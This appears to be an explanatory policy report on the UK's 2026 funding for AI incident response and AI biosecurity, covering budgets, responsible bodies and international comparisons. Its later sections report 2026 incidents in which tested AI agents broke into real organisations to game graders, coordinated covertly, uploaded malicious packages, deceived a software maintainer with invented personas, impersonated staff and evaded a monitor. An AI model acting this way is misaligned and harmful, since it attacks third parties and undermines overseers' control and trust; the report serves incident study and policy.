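# Government AI incident response and AI biosecurity programmes: funding, design and evaluation

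## What are AI incident response and AI biosecurity programmes?

AI incident response means detecting, stopping, investigating and recovering from events in which an AI system causes harm or does something nobody authorised. AI biosecurity programmes address both the biological threats that AI adds to and the use of AI against such threats. The UK's Chancellor, John Healey, presented a Budget on 28 October 2026 that included money for both. It set out £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit "to investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents" (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026) and £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab (AIBL), which is planned to apply AI to the detection and surveillance of biological threats (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Both were still only commitments at that point.

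### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set of frontier models keeps changing. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was one in October 2026, when British government scientists were testing it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a frontier model, that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human supervision. A chatbot asked about a software bug returns advice, whereas an agent given the same bug opens the files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. An agent's mistake has therefore usually taken effect before a person reads about it.

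An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure causes harm or unauthorised effects. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models for the UK, had one in July 2026. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems and, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), traced them to agents under test that had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The definition also covers systems that are not agents, such as a hospital triage tool that sent the sickest patients to the back of the queue. That incident would fall outside the remit of a unit for "agentic" incidents.

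A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. Suppose an AI agent tries to reach a computer outside its test environment and a network filter blocks the connection. Nobody is harmed, and unless someone has a reason to report it, nobody outside the company learns that only one filter prevented the connection. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, the government committed to looking at how organisations might identify and report near misses.

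In this report, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it, for example when an agent keeps running on machines its operator cannot reach. The Cabinet Office uses a broader phrase, covering autonomous systems that "evade human oversight" even if people can readily stop them. An agent that evaded monitoring for an hour before an engineer switched it off would count as a loss of control under the Cabinet Office's wording, but only as an incident under the stricter definition. The definition adopted in law will affect how many events a company has to report. The word "rogue" is also contested. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable called the label "a dangerous way of deflecting blame", as quoted in TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026). His concern is understandable because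 a company chose to run the agent, set its permissions and decided where to test it.

Incident response is the organised work of detecting, assessing, containing, investigating and recovering from an incident. Containing an incident means stopping it from continuing or spreading. Organisations already plan for cyber attacks in this way. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*, written for chartered accountants, advises that a plan should set out how to work with technology suppliers and security specialists to contain and investigate an attack, how to restore systems and data, and how to tell regulators and customers. The response to a misbehaving AI agent might start with cancelling its passwords and access keys, then preserving its logs so that investigators can reconstruct what it did.

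Biosecurity is protection against natural, accidental and deliberate biological threats to people, animals and plants. The 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak was unintentional and barely affected human health, but it cost the public sector £3 billion and the private sector £5 billion, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023).

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do a task with AI, compared with the same person using other resources. Because people may do better on a second attempt simply from practice, researchers compare similar groups instead. Suppose 20 trainees attempt a harmless laboratory procedure with a search engine and textbooks, and 5 succeed. Of 20 similar trainees who also have an AI model, 8 succeed. The uplift is 15 percentage points, though with groups this small the difference could be due to luck. A model that only repeats what any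 textbook contains gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

### Testing, responding and defending

Accounts of the October announcements tend to conflate three jobs. The first is testing models before their release, to find out what they can do and whether their safeguards hold. The second is responding once something has gone wrong. The third is strengthening defences generally, so that an attack or an outbreak does less damage whatever its cause. One TechRadar article moved from vulnerability scanning to model testing to "kill switches" within a few paragraphs, presenting them all as what the UK was doing about rogue agents. The government contributed to the confusion. On 24 October, HM Treasury put model testing, the biosecurity lab and new cyber defences under the heading "AI Security", but left out the response unit, which came with the Budget four days later.

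The division of labour in the UK looks roughly like this.

| Job | AI and cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | AISI | AISI, which also tests for biological misuse |
| Responding to incidents | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for cyber attacks; Government Cyber Unit across departments; National Agentic Security Unit for agents (not yet running) | UK Health Security Agency for people; Animal and Plant Health Agency for animals and plants |
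| Strengthening defences | National Cyber Shield and a new vulnerability centre at the NCSC (both new in the 2026 Budget) | AIBL (not yet running); national biosecurity centres |

AISI can test only the models that developers give it. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from British testers until American laboratories had finished with them, and by October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was telling reporters that the UK had kept its access after talks with the White House, according to TechRadar. Even with full access, a test only samples a model's behaviour under chosen conditions. It can show that a model is able to break into a network, but it can't establish what many copies of that model will do when other people use them. Testing also doesn't provide on-call staff to respond when one of those copies misbehaves.

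Response to cyber attacks is well established. The NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, over twice the previous year's number, according to the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026). Within Whitehall, the Government Cyber Unit coordinates the response to fast-moving incidents, as ministers told the UK Parliament in a January 2026 statement. Response to incidents involving AI agents was much less developed. On 12 October the NCSC and AISI were still working out how anyone should respond to them, and the Cabinet Office conceded that a major agent incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments plan for, and that responding to one would require new expertise.

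General defence was already producing measurable results. In the speech that Infosecurity Magazine covered, Narayan claimed that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time government bodies take to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. Faster repairs help against criminals, hostile states and stray AI agents, but they don't determine who investigates why an agent attacked or who orders its owner to switch it off.

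Existing cyber responders can handle some emergencies involving AI, as they did in the week before the Budget. On 22 October governments and companies took websites offline after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. Paul's *UK to build £300m AI 'biosecurity lab' to defend against future pandemics* reported that 32 British government services went down for a time, and that the NCSC worked with OpenAI, whose technology had found the flaws, to limit the damage. In these accounts no AI agent had escaped its operators. The emergency was a familiar kind of software vulnerability, so a National Agentic Security Unit would probably have had little to do.

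### Two meanings of "AI biosecurity"

"AI biosecurity" can mean stopping people from using AI to cause biological harm (misuse prevention) or using AI to find disease outbreaks sooner and develop vaccines and treatments faster (AI-enabled defence). Misuse prevention includes measuring how much models would help an attacker ("uplift"), limiting what models will do and for whom, and checking orders for synthetic DNA. It draws on model testers, security staff and DNA manufacturers, while AI-enabled defence draws on epidemiologists, sequencing laboratories and drug developers. Officials use both senses, sometimes in the same document. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) include reducing the risk that someone uses AI to develop bioweapons, and also invite bids for work on AI and diagnostics, therapeutics and vaccines.

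Journalists described the AI Biosecurity Lab (AIBL) in two ways. Paul, writing for the broadcaster LBC, presented it as a defence against future pandemics. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’* described it as protection against AI-assisted biological threats. The founding announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), gives some support to each description. It cites the danger that AI could lower barriers to harmful activity, and it includes AI-enabled risks among those the lab's research should address. But the lab's first tasks are early detection and faster countermeasures (vaccines, treatments and diagnostics), so Paul's description is the better guide to its initial work.

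The funding has the same focus. HM Treasury set a handful of purposes for the £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, of which AIBL is the largest part, and all of them are AI-enabled defence. The UK's work on misuse prevention happens elsewhere, mainly through AISI's testing and the safeguards that developers build into their own models.

AI-enabled defence offers some protection if misuse prevention fails, because a vaccine works equally well whether a virus came from an animal market, a laboratory accident or a terrorist using a chatbot. But that protection comes only once the organism is already circulating, and it would be a mistake to treat spending on surveillance as equivalent to spending on misuse prevention.

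### Why one Budget paid for both

HM Treasury argued on economic grounds that the gains from AI will come only if infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", and that the spending should give investors the confidence to build in Britain. This is a reason for a finance ministry to care about the threats, but not a reason for the state to pay rather than the companies.

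The better argument is that companies don't bear all the losses they could prevent. A developer that spends heavily on keeping its agents out of other people's computers pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to those people. The law had done little to correct this by October 2026. TechRadar noted that the companies whose agents had broken into other organisations' networks had faced scrutiny but no punishment. Similarly, a vaccine for a pathogen that may never spread has few buyers until an outbreak starts, which is late to begin developing one. In both cases private companies will spend less than the public would want, and the shortfall is worst for events that are rare and enormous.

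The 2023 strategy estimates the lifetime cost of COVID-19 to the UK government at £376 billion, about 2,300 times the £165 million for the new initiative. The initiative would therefore pay for itself, in government spending alone, if it lowered the probability of one more pandemic on that scale by 1 in 2,300, or about 0.04 percentage points. This is a reason to take the spending seriously but also to be suspicious, because almost any programme looks worthwhile on this kind of calculation and nobody can observe such a small change in probability.

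Agent incidents fit the pattern less well. Small ones weren't rare in 2026; OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar. The case for public money rests mostly on large incidents, such as ones that shut hospitals or banks, which remain hypothetical. The smaller incidents serve as warnings and practice.

Both programmes also need technical expertise. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) observed that many governments lack the technical understanding to police AI and rely on the companies to regulate themselves. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created AISI, argued that companies can't "mark their own homework". British governments have responded by setting up new bodies at some distance from departments, and Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI,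 Anthropic*, saw AIBL as confirming this pattern. The lab will be an independent non-profit, and the Cabinet Office wants it to recruit from industry and universities, as AISI has done. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade body techUK welcomed the lab for much the same reason, calling AI biosecurity a very specific field that needs its own technical talent.

But AIBL has much more to build on than the National Agentic Security Unit. British scientists have worked on biological defence at Porton Down in Wiltshire for most of a century, and the lab's partners already run surveillance, diagnostics and outbreak control. The UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* describes a further £1 billion for facilities of this sort. Its *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) covers Exercise Pegasus, a recent pandemic rehearsal that was the largest non-military national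 exercise the country has held. If AIBL builds a better detector, someone is already responsible for responding to its alerts. The National Agentic Security Unit has no comparable system to join, apart from the cyber responders, and will have to write most of its own procedures.

### A short history

Organised response to computer incidents began after November 1988, when a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of machines on the early internet. The administrators trying to stop it had no agreed way to reach one another. Within weeks, the US defence research agency DARPA had funded a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University as a single place to report incidents and get advice. Other countries and companies copied the model, and in 1990 the teams founded an international forum to share what they knew. The UK set up a national team in 2014 and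 merged it into the NCSC in 2016. Ten years later, the NCSC's annual review drew lessons from 337 incidents, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). Nobody has a comparable record of incidents involving AI agents.

The UK was working on biological security long before it published its first government-wide strategy in 2018. The second strategy, published in June 2023 after COVID-19, divided the work into four parts: understand, prevent, detect and respond. In it, the government also promised a responsible minister, regular exercises and a "Biothreats Radar" to monitor threats in real time. Its short passage on deliberate misuse raised concerns about online information and the growing number of skilled researchers, but did not mention AI. Three years later, the official case for a new laboratory included the possibility that AI lowers the barriers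 to misuse.

AISI came next. It was founded as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name in February 2025. Unlike the American response team of 1988 or the strategy of 2023, it was not set up in response to a disaster. The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, and described it as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. It had a mandate to study and test AI but no power to intervene when something went wrong. Funding for a response unit came only after the agent incidents of 2026.

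These precedents show roughly how long it takes to turn an announcement into a working service. AISI published its first test results in May 2024, six months after its launch. The Biothreats Radar took longer. Officials set out to scope it in June 2023, and the UK government reported it in operation in the review covering the year to July 2026.

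## How much public money has been committed, and to which bodies?

The lines for AI security, biosecurity and related cyber defence in the UK's October 2026 Budget add up to £479 million. The National Agentic Security Unit gets £40 million of that. Other totals given at the time ranged from £415 million to more than £700 million, mostly because people counted different things.

| Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Period given when announced |
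|---|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab (AIBL) | £100m | Apply AI to the detection and surveillance of biological threats | None |
| Rest of the National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £65m | Strengthen biosurveillance (continuous monitoring for signs of disease) and develop medical countermeasures for priority pathogens | None |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | £120m, on top of its existing budget | Test new AI systems, research their risks and develop technical standards | None |
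| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | Use AI tools to find cyber weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | None |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Build cyber defences that use AI agents | "First phase", length not given |
| Hospitals, schools, local authorities and other public services | £24m | Improve cyber security | None |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Investigate and respond to incidents caused by AI agents | None |
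| **Total** | **£479m** | | |

HM Treasury announced the first five lines on 24 October. The last two emerged on Budget day in reports such as Koopman (2026) in *Budget 2026*. The Cyber Shield is easy to confuse with the new unit because both involve AI agents. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response", in which AI agents defend against any attacker.

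The £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security firms. The other £35 million covers the rest of the phase, including scoping a regulatory sandbox, which would let companies try out defensive agents under a regulator's supervision.

### Reconciling the totals

techUK put the AI security money at "£415m+". That is exactly the sum of the four items in the Treasury's list of 24 October: £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for AISI, £70 million for NERV and £60 million for the Cyber Shield. It leaves out the £40 million unit and the £24 million for public services. Adding both gives £479 million.

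The £40 million is almost certainly separate from the £154 million that Professional Security (2026) reported for strengthening cyber defences. The magazine's account of the Budget mentions the two sums as separate investments. NERV, the Cyber Shield and the public services money also add up to exactly £154 million (70 + 60 + 24), and no combination of the known lines that includes the £40 million gives that total.

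The larger totals cover the government's whole AI package, including money that has little to do with security. On 24 October CNA reported a package of around £600 million. The items in it add up to £621 million, of which £206 million is for things like investment in British AI companies, a chip design academy and regional AI projects. By Budget day techUK counted more than £700 million. Its list adds a £60 million AI Pathfinder Fund and another £20 million for buying research and development from British companies, bringing the total to about £701 million, excluding the response unit. Adding the unit and the public services money would make it about £765 million.

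The headline figure rose by roughly £100 million in four days, but only £64 million of the funding announced between the two dates was for security. Even the £765 million figure is incomplete, because the NCSC will also get money for a training centre in Manchester, and CNA noted that the government hadn't specified how much. Security spending is also hard to separate from other spending, because the procurement scheme, for instance, will fund work on health care as well as on AI security and assurance.

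### How many years, and how much is new?

The Treasury's announcement gave no time period for any of the security funding. It did give one for the AI Economics Institute, which studies how AI affects jobs and growth and will get an extra £23 million over three years.

What £40 million can buy each year depends on the period it covers. It comes to about £13 million a year over three years, or £8 million a year over five. If a specialist costs £150,000 a year including overheads, and the unit spends everything on staff, it could employ about 90 people over three years or about 53 over five. Keeping a single post staffed day and night takes at least five people, so a unit that has to answer calls at weekends would soon feel the difference. The actual staff numbers would be lower, because the same budget would also have to pay for computers, secure premises and outside investigators.

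The Cyber Shield is the only programme with a known duration. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, it will run for five years, with the NCSC supplying the core platform and data while industry builds the defensive tools. But the £60 million covers only a first phase. Either that phase is long and annual spending is modest, or ministers will have to find more money before the five years end. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) left the government's longer-term plans to a forthcoming 10 Year Plan and the next spending review, where a later phase would have to compete for funding.

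The £120 million for AISI is new at least to AISI, because the Treasury called it additional. It may still have come from another programme in the same department or from elsewhere in government, rather than from an increase in planned government spending. Before the Budget, AISI described its funding as about £66 million a year, so the increase would be around 60% if the £120 million covers three years and around 36% if it covers five.

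techUK went further and called the AI security and cyber funding new, in contrast to the Budget's quantum computing money, which it said was repackaged. That contrast makes the judgement more credible, since a trade body that wanted only to flatter the government would have left it out. Still, techUK had lobbied for the AISI increase, and its verdict came in a short briefing for members. The Treasury's own assurance was that all policy in the Budget is "fully funded over the forecast". This rules out promises with no money behind them, but it is compatible with a department cutting an old programme to pay for a new one.

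Two earlier commitments may overlap with the Budget's cyber funding. In January ministers told the UK Parliament that the Government Cyber Action Plan was backed by more than £210 million to improve departments' defences. In April UK Government (2026) promised a further £90 million over three years for cyber resilience, including in small businesses, through existing schemes. Adding these to the Budget's £154 million gives at least £454 million for cyber defence announced in 2026. However, the £24 million for public services seems to serve much the same purpose as the January plan, and the announcements don't make clear whether it is additional. The £454 million is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of the new money in the three announcements.

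### Which department is responsible?

AISI has been part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's 2025–26 annual report covers AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. In June 2025, DSIT also took over the Government Cyber Directorate from the Cabinet Office, and with it responsibility for the cyber resilience of public services.

NERV will be based at the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. The NCSC is also building the Cyber Shield, and techUK names the Department for Culture, Media and Sport as its partner, which is surprising given DSIT's role in cyber security the year before. AIBL will be an independent non-profit, although the Cabinet Office published its founding announcement. The £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures has no named recipient, but the UK's existing health and animal disease agencies would be obvious candidates.

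Professional Security's account of the Budget did not name a host body for the National Agentic Security Unit. At the NCSC, the unit would start with staff who already run incident response around the clock. Alongside AISI, it would have researchers who know how frontier models behave and deal with their developers every week. A new body outside both would need agreements with each before it could do much.

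### Why £200 million of credits isn't £200 million

OpenAI and Anthropic will give AIBL up to £200 million in credits, which are prepaid allowances for using their AI models. That is twice the lab's public funding of £100 million in cash. Paul's headline for LBC called AIBL a £300 million lab, apparently by adding the two amounts together. The Treasury rightly kept them separate.

AIBL can use the credits only to run the provider's models, for example to analyse genetic sequences or search the scientific literature. Cash would also let it hire a virologist, buy a sequencing machine, rent a building, or use another company's models if they turned out to be better.

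The credits' value to the lab depends on what it would otherwise have bought. Suppose AIBL would have spent £20 million of its own money on these models. The first £20 million of credits then frees up £20 million in cash, which is as good as a grant. The other £180 million lets researchers run analyses that the lab wouldn't have thought worth the listed price, though some may prove useful.

The companies' offer of up to £200 million of model use will cost them less than that if they price their models above the cost of running them. The lab may also not use the full allowance. If it uses a quarter, the companies will have contributed £50 million of model use at listed prices, although the 2026 press release gives the larger figure. The offer is still welcome, because a lab built around AI will need to use frontier models heavily, which is expensive. But the £100 million that the UK has committed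 to AIBL is the figure to compare with other public spending.

### What other governments spend

The UK's spending is small compared with that of the companies whose models AISI tests. CNA put Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 at more than $12 billion, about £9 billion at CNA's exchange rate. The full £479 million is around 5% of that, and £40 million would cover less than two days of Anthropic's expenses. These bodies can investigate a developer's mistakes without matching its spending on computing, but they need to recruit from the same small group of specialists, and a company with that budget can outbid them.

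The UK's spending is large compared with what other governments spend on their AI institutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For fiscal year 2024, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. One press report put CAISI's 2026 funding at the same $10 million, or about £7.5 million. The UK AISI's annual budget was nearly nine times that even before the increase. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because CAISI can draw on staff and facilities elsewhere in NIST, and the 2024 figure was a cap within a much larger appropriation.

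American funding for incident response goes to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian government and infrastructure operators deal with cyber attacks. CISA had about $2.9 billion in fiscal 2024, far more than any comparable item in the British Budget, but that money covers every kind of cyber threat and much else. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 recommended that CISA revise its response playbooks to take account of AI. The plan can't appropriate money, so CISA would have to pay for the work from its general budget unless Congress added to it. The administration's "Super Intelligence Force" was named only in October 2026, after the 2026 fiscal year had closed, and its money would have to come from other agencies or later legislation.

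The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 with around €46.5 million in initial funding. The following year it offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The Office enforces the EU's AI Act for those models, and developers of the most capable ones must send it reports of serious incidents. Reviewing these reports and questioning developers is a different job from responding to an incident directly, for example by helping a hospital shut an AI agent out of its network.

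Canada's 2024 federal budget gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years. In late 2025, Australia announced A$29.9 million for an institute. Japan and South Korea placed theirs inside existing public research and technology bodies, so the institutes' spending is harder to separate from that of their parent bodies. All four governments set up their institutes mainly to test models, do research and advise other parts of government.

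The UK's £40 million is the only sum given here that a government labelled specifically for responding to incidents caused by AI agents. CISA has far more money for general incident response and far more experience of it, and an American company would probably call CISA first if an AI agent damaged its systems. The label matters when budgets are tight, because an agency with a general budget can decide that ransomware is more urgent.

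### Industry's welcome, and doubts about delivery

Technology industry figures quoted in ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) welcomed the Budget. techUK's chief executive, Julian David, called the package "strong", and Alexandra Rose of the security company Sophos saw NERV as an important chance to strengthen collective defences. Piero Gallucci of the data backup and recovery company Veeam praised the AISI and Cyber Shield money in particular. Companies that sell security products are likely to welcome government spending on security, so their approval is weak evidence that the money is well allocated.

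Their complaints are more informative, although most of the critics also have a commercial interest. James Mackay, who runs the security training company MetaCompliance, pointed out in Professional Security that nobody yet knew when the Cyber Shield's tools would be deployed or how far they would act without human oversight. He also argued that most of the money was for national defences, while many attacks begin with an employee's mistake. Mark Boost of Civo, a British cloud provider, doubted that the wider AI funding would reach British companies, because public bodies have for years bought their cloud services from American ones. techUK itself noted that the government's roadmap for third-party assurance (independent checks on AI systems) had no dedicated funding. As a delivery partner on the roadmap, techUK has an interest in that funding, but the gap is still odd in a Budget so concerned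 with trust in AI.

Others doubted whether organisations were ready to use what the government was paying for. In Entrepreneur United Kingdom's *Budget puts tech ambition to the test*, Rob Robinson of C86 warned that operators of critical infrastructure can't simply add AI to their existing systems. In *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, Galbraith (2026) similarly thought the success of NERV and the Cyber Shield would depend on execution as well as technology. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, has blamed decades of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

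The Budget gives this worry some support, as it has £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses and £24 million for security across hospitals, schools, councils and other public services. Finding weaknesses with AI already seems feasible. techUK reports that an NCSC pilot called Project DROMOS found hundreds of potential issues in government code. Somebody then has to check and repair them, often in an understaffed IT department. The UK has more than 30,000 schools, so even if they received the whole £24 million, each would get less than £800. Spending the money centrally on shared services might achieve more, but a hospital with old equipment will still need money to replace it.

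The National Cyber Action Plan also appears to have been delayed. In April the government said it would publish the plan in the summer, but at the start of December the plan was not due until the following week, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

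## What incidents would a government AI response unit handle?

Judging by the cases of 2026, a government unit would mostly deal with AI agents that broke into one organisation's systems while being tested by another. Existing bodies can lead on most other AI incidents, such as crimes committed with AI or a bank losing a model it relies on. The Budget described the National Agentic Security Unit's job in a single phrase, so the known cases are the best guide to what it would do.

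### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, for a smaller part. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' versions have, so it could measure what the models could do without them.

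OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research into OpenAI to find out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many were stuck on tasks that had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that 198 of the 898 tasks in the agents' test had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

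The agents were trying to cheat. Most already had the answers they needed but assumed that an automated marker would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the marker worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

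Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself. On 16 July it disclosed the attack and said it had gone to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about agents interfering with its internal systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they contacted Hugging Face, it told them that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

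It took nine days from the start of the break-in to establish whose agents were behind it. Someone with access to both companies' evidence might have identified them sooner, and a few days would have mattered because the agents were still running. Between 13 and 19 July, they turned back to OpenAI's own networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and found internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the same hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal server. They took it offline and made repairs, and testing resumed two days later. The leaders handling the repair did not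 realise that agents had been communicating with one another. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) described these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI has conceded that some could have triggered an earlier response.

Stopping the agents took longer than finding them. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, reported that it had shut down all work on that family of research models by 23 July, and ended training and use of the model and its derivatives on 25 July. It then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July. Only OpenAI could do this, since the model ran on its machines. An outside responder could at most have pressed the company to act faster and checked that nothing was left running.

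METR's investigation is the closest example so far of what a government unit might do, but it had limits. The team had six days on site. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, excluded its own handling of the incident from the scope and could redact non-public information, although METR reported that the redactions removed nothing important beyond what the text marks. METR also said that, while drafting, it had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, which an investigator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about.

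### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether the same thing had happened to its own models. Anthropic began the check on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported three intrusions among 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April. In each case, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did.

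Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the roughly one hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's web application, but stopped once it identified the target as real. No person intervened during any of the three incidents.

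Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached did not know they had been attacked, so they would probably never have called a government hotline. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the victim knew about the attack but not who was behind it.

The count rose to four in August. While assembling records for a METR investigation, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed, which included a January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The scan found all four known cases and nothing else as serious. That is fairly reassuring, but Anthropic also found that one type of AI monitor it had tested would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as a simulation.

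One outside company, Irregular, built the test environments in all four cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore treats them as a fault in the testing supply chain rather than four separate model failures. This is partly right, although the models behaved differently once they were online. A single supplier's mistake can cause incidents at several developers, and a central responder could warn that supplier's other customers.

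### The incident at AISI

AISI had its own incident in the same fortnight. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI attributed 17 to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. No agent had escaped containment, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer wasn't fooled and refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because somebody was careful.

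The agents' activity started on 25 July, and AISI's security monitoring flagged it on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and they worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted. AISI published its account on 4 August. It responded much faster than OpenAI, partly because it was dealing with a single exercise that it fully controlled. However, the alert came from general network monitoring, because nobody was watching the exercise itself in real time.

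The case is also relevant to where the new unit should be placed, because a unit within AISI would have had to investigate its own parent body. AISI recognised the problem with investigating itself and planned an independent review by METR.

### Other cases

Meta and Google have each disclosed one escape from a testing environment, as TechRadar noted. OpenAI has disclosed many more incidents, including a break-in at an Australian government health statistics website in June. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reported on 1 October that the company was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for further cases, and that the Hugging Face incident was still the most severe it had found.

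A small organisation can also cause an incident of this kind. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of reporting by the security news site BleepingComputer, describes an October experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task involving questions from a mathematics test run by Epoch AI, a research organisation, and told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website, and some later posed as Epoch staff. After the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found their way back to the real one. Epoch noticed the activity and set up a channel for the agents to message its staff. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. If this second-hand account is accurate, a unit with contacts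 only at the large developers would not have known whom to call.

### How typical are these cases?

The OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents all happened during tests with reduced safeguards. None occurred in ordinary commercial use, as a legal analysis on Mondaq stressed. Anthropic later checked the safeguards on its released products and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the company's first three intrusions, and that the separate controls in its coding product would have blocked two of them. Customers' agents are therefore probably less dangerous than the ones in these tests, though Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards on cases it already knew about.

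Most of the cases are also public only because the organisation running the agents chose to disclose them. The exception is the attack that Hugging Face announced before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. A developer with no known incidents may not have searched its records for them.

The widest count comes from Manifold Security. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the company logged 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, with a median of 70 days from an agent's first action to disclosure. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version. Manifold sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its complaint about missing detail is consistent with the published accounts.

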